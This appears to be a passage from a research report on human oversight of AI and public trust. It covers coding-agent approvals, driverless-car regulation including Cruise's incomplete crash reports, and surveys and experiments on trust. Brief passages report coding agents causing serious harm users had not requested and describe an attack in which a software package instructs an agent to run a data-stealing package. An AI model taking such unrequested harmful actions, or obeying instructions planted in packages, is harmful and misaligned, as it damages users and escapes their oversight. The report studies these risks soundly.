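Others defend human oversight for reasons besides accuracy. *Better together*, an analysis of the EU's AI Act, connects it to accountability and empathy as well as the correction of bias. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain to a person that she missed the deadline because she was in hospital. That is a good argument for a right to appeal, but a weaker one for having an official briefly review 960 claims a day. Being heard may also affect how much the public trusts the decision.

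### When less human review is an improvement

If people catch so little, removing them should sometimes help, and in Anthropic's experiment it would have. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, but it would also have interrupted every user dozens of times per session.

Weaker evidence from real use supports this finding. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

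*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result in medicine, from a 2024 randomized trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, yet physicians who could use it gained almost nothing. Models have improved a great deal since then. However, the trial used cases in which someone had already examined the patient and written down the facts that mattered, which is much of the work in a clinic.

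The independent developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe. But he points out that Anthropic's automated check still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. He also doubts the check could stop an attack in which an innocent-looking software package tells the agent to run a second package that steals data. He would rather limit what the agent can reach, which works even when both the user and the automated check miss a dangerous command.

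Users still exercise some judgment. They rejected only 3 percent of Claude's requests to run a command, but 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval. Programmers have opinions about plans, and there are few enough plans to read. Anthropic argues against laws that would require approval of every action, and on this evidence it is right, even though such laws would also hurt its business. For high-stakes changes to live systems, the company still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves.

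People who stop routinely approving a coding agent's actions seem to be changing how they oversee it more than weakening their oversight, as long as they can still read the plan, interrupt the work and undo the damage. This is harder to conclude about the organizations in JumpCloud's survey that let agents take high-risk actions with no human review, because nobody has published comparable tests of their agents.

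The case for less review is also weaker when the harm falls on someone else. A programmer who stops checking an AI's work may lose her own files, and she will usually find out. But when recruiters stop checking, their employer loses little, and an applicant rejected by mistake may never learn of it.

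## Driverless cars: lighter federal oversight and public fear

A driverless car's mistakes are harder to overlook than a hiring tool's. Parents film the cars driving around stopped school buses, and companies have had to report crashes to the US government since 2021. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a drivers' club, has also surveyed Americans about their fear of driverless cars since 2016. Few other AI products have as long a record of both oversight and public trust.

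### Who can stop a driverless car

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can test them afterward but does not approve new models. The standards do not measure how well software drives, so a company can add a driving system to an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals without federal permission. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, started this way. A company needs an exemption if its car lacks equipment the standards require.

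Once the cars are on the road, NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update. States decide whether the cars can operate. California requires separate permits to test the cars, to deploy them and to carry paying passengers, and it can suspend a permit immediately.

### Narrower crash reports

In April 2025 the Trump administration revised the federal order that requires companies to report crashes, though some people had expected a repeal. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the order's basic structure stayed the same and that some of its duties became significantly easier. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, wanted companies to "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

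NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, up from one (Mayer Brown, 2025). A crash is serious if someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag goes off, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

The order also covers "Level 2" systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. If the only serious consequence of a crash is that a vehicle needs towing, companies must report it for automated driving systems but not for Level 2 systems. Companies report less serious crashes of automated cars monthly, and no longer have to include some of the most minor ones. For example, they don't have to tell NHTSA if a human driver bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage.

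The loss of minor reports matters little. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which automation was engaged. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a typical person would probably have reported only 22 percent of these crashes to the police. Under the old rules, even scraping a car's underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash. The change for Level 2 systems is more serious, because a car can need towing after a dangerous failure even if nobody goes to hospital, and far more people drive these cars than ride in robotaxis.

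The worst gap in the data predates the 2025 changes. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most of their cars. IIHS could do so only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their written description of a crash confidential, and Tesla has often done so. Without the description, a reader may learn that a car hit a cyclist but not what the car was doing at the time.

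The order expires in April 2028, though the agency has planned to propose a permanent rule, according to Mondaq. Until then, a company that reports late or falsely risks fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

### Faster exemptions, fewer staff and new rules

NHTSA has also made exemptions easier to get. One program covers automated vehicles without parts that only a human driver needs, such as windshield wipers. The Automotive Service Association (2025) explains that the program was once limited to foreign-made vehicles. The agency opened it to American-made ones in 2025. Amazon's Zoox, which builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel, received the first such exemption that August. The program is for research and demonstrations. A company that wants to sell such vehicles or charge for rides needs a different exemption, limited to 2,500 vehicles a year. In June 2025 the agency promised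 to decide those applications in months instead of years.

NHTSA has fewer people to decide exemption applications. Its staff fell by more than a quarter in 2025, from about 770 to about 555, mostly because employees accepted the administration's offers to leave. Earlier layoffs had removed several of its few specialists in automated driving. Some of the exemption work may have been unnecessary, but a smaller staff that reviews more applications in less time will probably examine each one less closely. The loss of staff fits the strict definition of erosion better than the new five-day deadline for crash reports does, since the agency still receives the reports but may have nobody with time to study them.

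NHTSA has kept investigating, though. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and that December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to fix their software. Austin's school district reported that the cars kept passing its buses even after an update. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates accidents but can't order recalls, then began its own inquiry. NHTSA also opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas whose driver-assistance software may break traffic laws.

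Some new rules fill old gaps. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to get state authorization, which they previously did not need, before they run cars without a driver. Since July 2026, police in California can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Officers previously had no one to ticket because the car had no driver. That month the Trump administration was working on federal safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). If it finishes them, federal rules will cover driving as well as equipment, which would be a larger change than anything the administration removed from the crash reports.

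### What Cruise left out

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in 2023. In August of that year, California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran into her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. The human driver fled.

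Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day they met regulators and played a video of the crash, but did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the company had meant to let the video "speak for itself", and that connection problems had interrupted playback in some meetings. Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging.

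The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 because it considered the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. That December, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited the cost of expanding and growing competition.

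The concealment probably did more damage to Cruise's relations with regulators than the crash did. A human driver had started the accident, and Cruise had a software fix within about five weeks. The damage from its incomplete account was harder to repair, because regulators rely on companies to explain what their cars did. Waymo's experience is consistent with this. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash and NHTSA opened an investigation, but the company kept operating. The cases differ, though, because the child was much less badly hurt than the victim in the Cruise crash and Waymo had a better safety record.

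The case also shows that mandatory crash reporting can help even when a company files a bad report. Without a duty to report, Cruise could have kept quiet about the dragging without breaking a federal rule. The 2025 order keeps that duty.

### The AAA survey and the timeline

AAA surveys drivers on whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, reported that the share who were afraid fell from 78 to 63 percent during 2017, then rebounded after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The table adds later figures from Insurance Journal (2019), Teslarati (2024) and InsideEVs.

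| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Events since the previous survey listed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber test car kills a pedestrian |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2021 | 54% | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
| 2022 | 55% | Federal crash reporting begins |
| 2023 | 68% | First federal crash reports published; paid driverless rides begin in San Francisco |
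| 2024 | 66% | Cruise crash, concealment and suspension |
| January 2025 | 61% | Penalties against Cruise; General Motors withdraws |

The wording used to describe these figures has varied. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) described people "too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle". The 2025 results split drivers into 61 percent who were afraid, 26 percent who were unsure and 13 percent who would trust the car. It is therefore safer to compare the figures from 2021 onward with each other than with the earlier ones.

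Some of the changes may also be due to chance. Puma (2025), in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, reports a sample of 888 and a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. Two surveys of that size can easily differ by about six points even if public opinion hasn't changed. The rise after the Uber death and the jump in 2023 are larger than that, but the declines in 2024 and 2025 are not.

Neither Cruise's crash nor its concealment shows up in the series. The 13-point jump came in a survey taken months before the crash, and fear was about the same afterward. Cruise may have kept fear from falling, but the survey can't show that. The crash may also have made people more afraid while the suspension reassured them. Knowles and Richards would predict both effects, because their theory holds that people trust a technology when they see its rule-breakers punished. A yearly survey with no questions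 about Cruise or its regulators can't separate the two.

The cause of the 2023 jump is uncertain too. AAA's director of automotive research, Greg Brannon, had not expected it but pointed to high-profile crashes, according to Teslarati. The federal government had published its first crash reports in June 2022, which led to alarming headlines. More oversight may therefore have made people more afraid, at least for a time, by publicizing crashes they would not otherwise have heard of.

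The 2025 cuts to crash reporting came five months after AAA's January 2025 survey, so they cannot explain any of the results in the table. The share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car fell from 15 percent in 2022 (reported by Kelley Blue Book) to 9 percent in 2024, before the federal government had loosened any oversight.

A separate survey by AAA's research charity, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, does extend past the change. For *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), about 2,000 people each summer watched a video about levels of automation, then said how much they would trust each level "to reduce the likelihood of a crash happening". Between 2019 and 2025, trust in cars that drive themselves fell, while trust in Level 2 systems rose. Comfort with fully automated robotaxis also fell, but comfort with fully automated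 trains rose. In 2025, 81 percent of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a car able to drive itself anywhere would malfunction.

Drivers are thus growing more confident in the systems that a human must supervise. IIHS warns that supervising them is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much. The 2025 order no longer requires some reports for these same systems.

### Waymo's crash rates

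Public fear of driverless cars has fallen less than their measured safety would predict. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver. It calculates that its cars had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and that human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance in the same areas. Its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 0.71 per million miles, 82 percent lower than the rate of 3.91 for human drivers. These counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

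The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because busy streets have more crashes. It also assumes that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes, and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73 percent.

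The comparison still has weaknesses, some of which the company acknowledges. It does not adjust for time of day, although late-night driving is more dangerous. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so Waymo is being compared with existing traffic, not with a sober driver in a new car. A rival's cars could be much worse than Waymo's, and the public might not know.

IIHS reached a similar conclusion with its own method. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and excluded crashes too minor for most people to report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. Their overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 percent higher. IIHS concluded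 that the cars are safer "on a limited scale", but that federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The study was independent, but it depended on Waymo to provide the mileage.

### Riders and everyone else

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who have not. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Overall, 71 percent said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Among those who had ridden in one, 40 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 percent of those who had not.

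Both groups live under the same federal rules, so differences in federal law cannot explain the gap, which supports the view that trust comes from experience. AAA Oregon/Idaho quotes an AAA official who expects that, as people try the technology, "some of the fears may quickly subside". But people who fear driverless cars avoid them, so riders were probably already more comfortable with them before their first trip. To measure the effect of riding, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a ride, and preferably choose at random who gets a free one.

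Seeing driverless cars every day may make people a little more accepting of them. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that people in cities where Waymo operates accept the cars more readily than people elsewhere, though that could also be because Waymo chose cities where it expected to be welcome. Distrust is still common in Los Angeles County, where Waymo has driven more than 50 million miles. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents, most doubted the safety of driverless ride services and only 5 percent had recently used one, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

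People who are nervous about driverless cars can call a human driver instead, but they cannot avoid sharing the road with the cars when they cross the street. Texans, who have several robotaxi services, support self-driving vehicles in principle but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, according to a poll described by Ardary (2026) in *Poll*.

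## What surveys show about trust in AI and support for rules

AAA asks drivers about a single product, but most pollsters ask about AI in general and measure several kinds of trust. Someone can rely on a chatbot's answers, distrust the company that built it, and doubt that the government could regulate either one. Headlines about "trust in AI" often don't distinguish between these kinds of trust.

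### Trust in AI, in companies and in governments

The largest recent study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The consulting firm KPMG partly funded it, but the University of Melbourne team worked independently. The main question was "How willing are you to trust AI?" Each respondent answered it about either AI in general or one randomly chosen use of AI.

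Overall, 46 percent of respondents were willing to trust AI. The figure was 52 percent for healthcare and 42 percent for human resources, which includes hiring tools. While 65 percent believed AI gives accurate and useful output, only 52 percent considered it safe, secure and ethical.

Trust in companies varies widely by country. In emerging economies, 84 percent of respondents had at least moderate confidence that big technology companies would develop and use AI in the public interest, compared with 64 percent in advanced economies. Americans are more doubtful, and in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

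Two surveys from the spring of 2025 asked people whether they trust their own government to regulate AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and an average of 54 percent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Trust ranged from 81 percent in Singapore to 31 percent in the United States. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that a median of 55 percent across 25 countries trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults from January 8 to April 26, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

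The two averages nearly match, but the results for individual countries differ. In the United States, 44 percent of people trusted the government in Pew's survey, compared with 31 percent in Ipsos's. In Germany, at least roughly two-thirds did in Pew's survey, compared with about half in Ipsos's. The surveys asked about different qualities, and a government can seem effective without seeming responsible. They also offered different answer choices and recruited people differently. A figure from one survey is therefore a poor baseline for a figure from another.

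### Trust before and after the rules changed

The table shows questions that the same organization asked more than once. Gillespie and colleagues can compare answers over time for only the 17 countries they had also surveyed in late 2022.

| What people said | Earlier | Latest | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI (17 countries) | 52% (2022) | 43% (2024) | Gillespie and colleagues |
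| AI regulation is needed (17 countries) | 71% (2022) | 71% (2024) | Gillespie and colleagues |
| AI does more harm than good (US) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Gallup |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly (US) | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) | Gallup |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (2024) | 59% (2026) | Pew |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% (2024) | 67% (2026) | Pew |

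Formal oversight of AI grew between 2022 and 2024. Biden signed his executive order, Colorado passed its first AI law, and the EU adopted the AI Act. Yet people became less willing to rely on AI in 12 of the 17 countries surveyed, and their average rating of the rules did not change. In Germany, the share who considered the rules adequate fell from 41 to 31 percent, even though the AI Act had entered into force a few months before the second survey. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that people grew warier because they had used AI more and seen its limits.

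Federal oversight then shrank, starting with the repeal of Biden's order in January 2025. The latest Pew Research Center figures, in *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), come from the same survey of February 17 to 23, 2026, that asked about driverless cars. They show that distrust of the government as a regulator had risen by five points since 2024. Distrust rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats but fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans, which suggests that the overall increase was not simply a mild reaction to deregulation.

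Republicans and Democrats saw the same rules repealed, so many respondents were probably judging the president. Democrats may also have disliked the repeal and Republicans may have welcomed it, but in that case less oversight would still have raised confidence in the government among a large part of the public. The reversal had begun by the spring of 2025, when 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the government to regulate AI effectively, according to IT-Online's account of the international survey.

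The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose by eight points in a year, but it had already been 40 percent in 2023 before falling. The change was greatest among adults under 30, from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in the last year. In most countries, younger people are more trusting than older people. Gillespie and colleagues found that 51 percent of those aged 18 to 34 were willing to trust AI, compared with 38 percent of those 55 and older.

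International surveys also disagree. In the 17 countries, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50 to 41 percent between 2022 and 2024. Ipsos, which asks about "products and services using artificial intelligence" in a different set of countries, recorded a rise from 55 to 59 percent between 2024 and 2025. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) concludes that attitudes changed suddenly when ChatGPT arrived and have not shifted much since. If so, public opinion changed little while governments wrote, delayed and repealed most of their AI rules.

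Pew finished its interviews in February 2026, more than three months before the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and seven months before the White House accord, so these results don't show how Americans reacted to either event.

### Using AI without trusting it

The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center, which changed the question slightly between surveys. Over the same period, Americans' confidence in the companies that make chatbots did not increase, as the table shows. This is surprising if experience creates trust, as one of the two accounts of trust holds.

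Part of the puzzle comes from how pollsters count users, because the high figures for use include many people who have hardly tried AI. Gillespie and colleagues report that 66 percent of people use AI regularly, but they include anyone who uses it every few months. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from February 13 to 16, 63 percent of Americans had used AI but only 23 percent used it regularly, while 58 percent trusted it little or not at all.

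The stakes of each use also matter. Much chatbot use, such as asking for a film recommendation, exposes people to very little harm. In Pew's survey, 42 percent of Americans used chatbots to search for information and 25 percent for fun, while 20 percent used them for medical advice.

People may also trust themselves to handle a tool that they don't trust on its own. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured net trust, the share of Americans who trust someone to use AI responsibly minus the share who do not. Net trust was +16 for respondents themselves, +7 for their families and −14 for AI companies. It was even lower for the federal government.

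That self-confidence is partly misplaced. In the 47-country study, two in three employees admitted relying on AI output at work without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes because of AI. Only 53 percent said they trusted AI for work, so at least some employees act as if they trust it more than they say they do, much like the programmers who approved nearly every command. Many may be too busy to check, and half feared being left behind if they did not use AI.

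At any given time, AI users trust AI more than other people do. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 31 percent of Americans trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 46 percent of AI users. If using AI caused much of this difference, trust should have risen as millions of people started using it. It did not, which suggests that early users were more trusting to begin with, or that people learn about AI's failures as well as its benefits from using it. Young Americans illustrate the second possibility. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, and those under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

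### Wanting rules from a government they distrust

Americans' support for AI rules is broad. In a survey of 1,330 citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026, 65 percent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI and 8 percent "too much", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Those who answered "too little" included 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans. Even among the few people who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive", 43 percent wanted more regulation.

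In Pew's survey from the same weeks, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. That figure and the 65 percent who want more rules add up to 132 percent, so if both are accurate, at least 32 percent of Americans want more rules but have little or no confidence in the government to regulate well.

People can support rules for AI and still doubt that the government will regulate it well. Those who believe the government has neglected AI have good reason for that doubt, and people can want a rule without wanting politicians to apply it. Vigers and Lall found that 72 percent of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, while 48 percent chose the government and 37 percent chose the companies themselves. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord seem to match what most Americans wanted, although a preference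 for independent experts does not settle who should choose and pay them.

Support for AI rules appears stronger or weaker depending on the alternative people are offered. Vigers and Lall report that 80 percent of Americans would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent preferred speed. In a survey commissioned by Google, Ipsos asked people to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI and protecting affected industries through regulation. Among Americans, 44 percent chose regulation and 53 percent chose innovation, according to Stanford HAI. Ipsos interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries between September 22 and October 10, 2025, according to its *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026).

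Google's question leans against regulation, because few people oppose advances in medicine and "protecting industries" sounds like a favor to business. Gallup's leans toward it, because "safety" and "data security" are hard to reject. Responses from India show how much the wording matters. Indians were the least likely of 47 nationalities to say in Gillespie and colleagues' survey that AI regulation is needed, at 48 percent, but the most likely of 21 to choose regulation in Google's survey, at 54 percent.

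In a 2025 survey in all 50 states, 41 percent of Americans said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27 percent said it would go too far, and about a third were not sure. In Stanford HAI's breakdown, more people in every state worried about too little regulation than about too much. The share worried about too little was highest among people aged 65 and older, at 51 percent, and varied little by party.

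### High trust in countries with few AI rules

Gillespie and colleagues found that 76 percent of respondents in India, which had no general law on AI at the time of the survey, were willing to trust the technology, compared with 25 percent in Finland, which the EU's AI Act covers. Such comparisons can suggest that rules make people nervous about AI.

Other pairs suggest the opposite. China has had binding rules for public chatbots since 2023, and 68 percent of its respondents trusted AI. In Japan, which had no binding AI law, only 28 percent did. The AI Act's effects in practice could not have lowered trust in Finland, because its first obligations took effect in February 2025, after the survey had ended. Distrust may instead lead to laws, since politicians have more reason to regulate a technology that voters fear. In Finland, 86 percent of people said AI regulation was needed, the highest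 share in the study.

National income fits the pattern better than the number of rules does. In emerging economies, 57 percent of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. But across the whole sample, 69 percent of people who placed themselves in a high income group trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of those who placed themselves in a low one. Low personal income therefore does not explain the higher trust in emerging economies, so the cause must be something else about those economies or about the people there who answer online surveys.

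In the Indian sample, 87 percent had a university degree, a far higher share than in the general population. Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, and the gap between the two groups of countries remained. But no adjustment can show what people who are not online think. Stanford HAI also points out that in this survey AI use at work looks highest in emerging economies, while data on whole populations show more AI use in richer countries.

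General confidence in institutions explains some of the remaining gap. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that trust in institutions can stand in for trust in AI, and India seems to be an example. Nearly nine in ten Indians in Pew's survey trusted their government to regulate AI, although only 14 percent had heard a lot about AI, according to The Living Library, so most were probably not judging AI policy in detail. People seem to judge foreign regulators similarly. A median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* links these ratings to how favorably people see each power overall.

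But confidence in government cannot explain the whole gap. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65 percent of people in emerging economies and 58 percent in advanced ones had at least moderate confidence in governments' own use of AI, a difference of 7 points. For big technology companies, the difference was 20 points. People in emerging economies were also more likely to have seen or experienced AI's benefits, by 82 percent to 65 percent. An AI tool that gives medical information is more useful in a town without a doctor. Benefits and confidence in companies therefore explain the gap better than a shortage of rules does, though the online samples probably exaggerate its size.

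### Belief in the rules and knowledge of them

The best survey evidence that trust depends on oversight also comes from the 47-country study. People who thought AI regulation was adequate were much more likely to trust AI (the correlation was 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In a statistical model comparing possible influences on trust, confidence in institutions had a weight of 0.62, expected benefits 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11, and worry about risks −0.08.

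This supports Knowles and Richards's theory less than it appears to. The "institutions" in the model include technology companies, banks, retailers and universities as well as laws, so the 0.62 does not measure the effect of regulation alone. The questions about regulation also overlap with those about trust. One of the four statements about regulation was that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable with the use of AI". Anyone who already trusts AI will tend to agree with that, whatever the law is.

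Trust could also shape opinions of the law. People who have used a chatbot happily for a year may assume it is properly regulated. Or a third factor could produce both attitudes. High earners were more likely than low earners to trust AI and also to call the rules adequate, by 69 to 28 percent, perhaps because they have had better experiences with AI. Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from their data, since they surveyed each person only once and relied on self-reports.

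The relationship between trust in AI and support for rules can be positive or negative, depending on which opinion about rules a survey measures. People who think the existing rules are adequate trust AI more, but people who want to keep safety rules trust it less. In Gallup's survey, 30 percent of those who favored keeping the rules trusted AI, compared with 56 percent of those who preferred faster development. People who distrust AI have more reason to want safety rules, so this gap does not show that the rules reduce trust.

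In the 47 countries, 83 percent of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5 percent in the Czech Republic to 49 percent in China. Yet 43 percent of respondents considered the rules adequate. Even if the 17 percent who knew of a rule all approved, at least 26 percent of respondents considered the rules adequate without knowing of any, so their answers measure a general feeling that someone is in charge.

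That feeling may still matter, since Knowles and Richards never expected the public to study the rules. But a government can change the law without changing the feeling. If hardly anyone has heard of impact assessments, few people will notice if the government abolishes them, and a new protection can go unnoticed too. To find out whether oversight itself affects trust, researchers have to ensure that some people know about a rule and others do not, and then compare how much the two groups trust AI.

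## What experiments and models show about oversight and trust

Several research teams have made such comparisons, usually with labels or short descriptions instead of laws. They tell some participants that experts have certified an AI system, or that a person will review its decisions, and tell the others nothing. Most teams then ask participants how much they trust the system, but far fewer check whether participants rely on it when they have something to lose.

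### Certification labels

The strongest results in favor of labels come from three online experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation. The second experiment added a more detailed label, which listed seven requirements from an EU expert group. The third tested the detailed label again, but half the participants judged a music recommendation system instead of MyJob. The table shows how much each label raised ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with no label.

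| Participants | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 volunteers, mostly in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 232 volunteers, mostly in Germany | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 232 volunteers (same experiment) | Detailed | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 846 people, nearly all in the UK | Detailed | +0.77 | +0.55 |

The detailed label raised people's intention to use the system by nearly 2.5 points among volunteers recruited through social media, but by only about half a point in a sample chosen to resemble the British population. The smaller figure is the better guide to public opinion, though even that may overstate the label's appeal. The comparison group in the third experiment read that the system "has not received a certification label", so part of the gap could come from suspicion of the unlabeled system.

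The label worked about as well for songs as for jobs, although people have more reason to care about certification when a job depends on it. As a side effect, people who had seen a certified system trusted an uncertified one less.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals did not generally raise trust in AI systems, though they did among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This supports the earlier point that an auditor's approval reassures only people who believe the auditor. Participants wanted verification of AI systems more than any other kind of assurance, but they understood verification seals the least.

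Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, had been more optimistic after 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. They concluded that labels can communicate trustworthiness and ease worries, particularly about privacy. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) credits the Wischnewski team with a possible explanation for the conflicting results, which is that labels matter most for systems people already consider moderately trustworthy and would do little for systems people trust completely or not at all. The team used this idea to interpret a null result, so it still needs to be tested directly.

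### Promises about government AI and human review

Governments describe their safeguards more often than they label them. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest of the University of Antwerp tested whether such descriptions could convince citizens that a particular AI project was trustworthy. The safeguards included legal compliance, fairness and a human in the loop. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports that in the team's 2023 online experiment in Belgium, general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust or their support for the policy. Participants' privacy concerns and existing trust in government or AI predicted their answers better.

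The same review also cites a 2024 survey in Portugal, which found that transparency and strong regulation were the most important factors in building trust in government AI. People can hold that view and still ignore a paragraph about safeguards, because they don't believe it or because they assumed the safeguards already existed.

Human involvement has a clearer effect on trust. In a survey experiment, 2,100 people in Hungary judged hypothetical decisions about medical diagnoses, hiring, transportation and investments. They considered decisions with human involvement more trustworthy than automated ones, except for investments. The timing of the human review can also matter. In a medical experiment, when the physician saw the AI's output together with the patient's information, people rated AI that suggested a diagnosis less favorably than AI that only described the data. The difference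 disappeared when the physician formed an independent view first. Participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the physician, which is reasonable given the experimental evidence of automation bias.

Like all of the studies above, *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) measured stated attitudes. Participants saw descriptions of companies that varied in five qualities. Transparency and benevolence raised trust the most, ahead of standards and guidelines. A company might therefore gain more trust by explaining itself well than by following outside standards, even though the company controls the explanation.

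### What people do when they cannot judge quality

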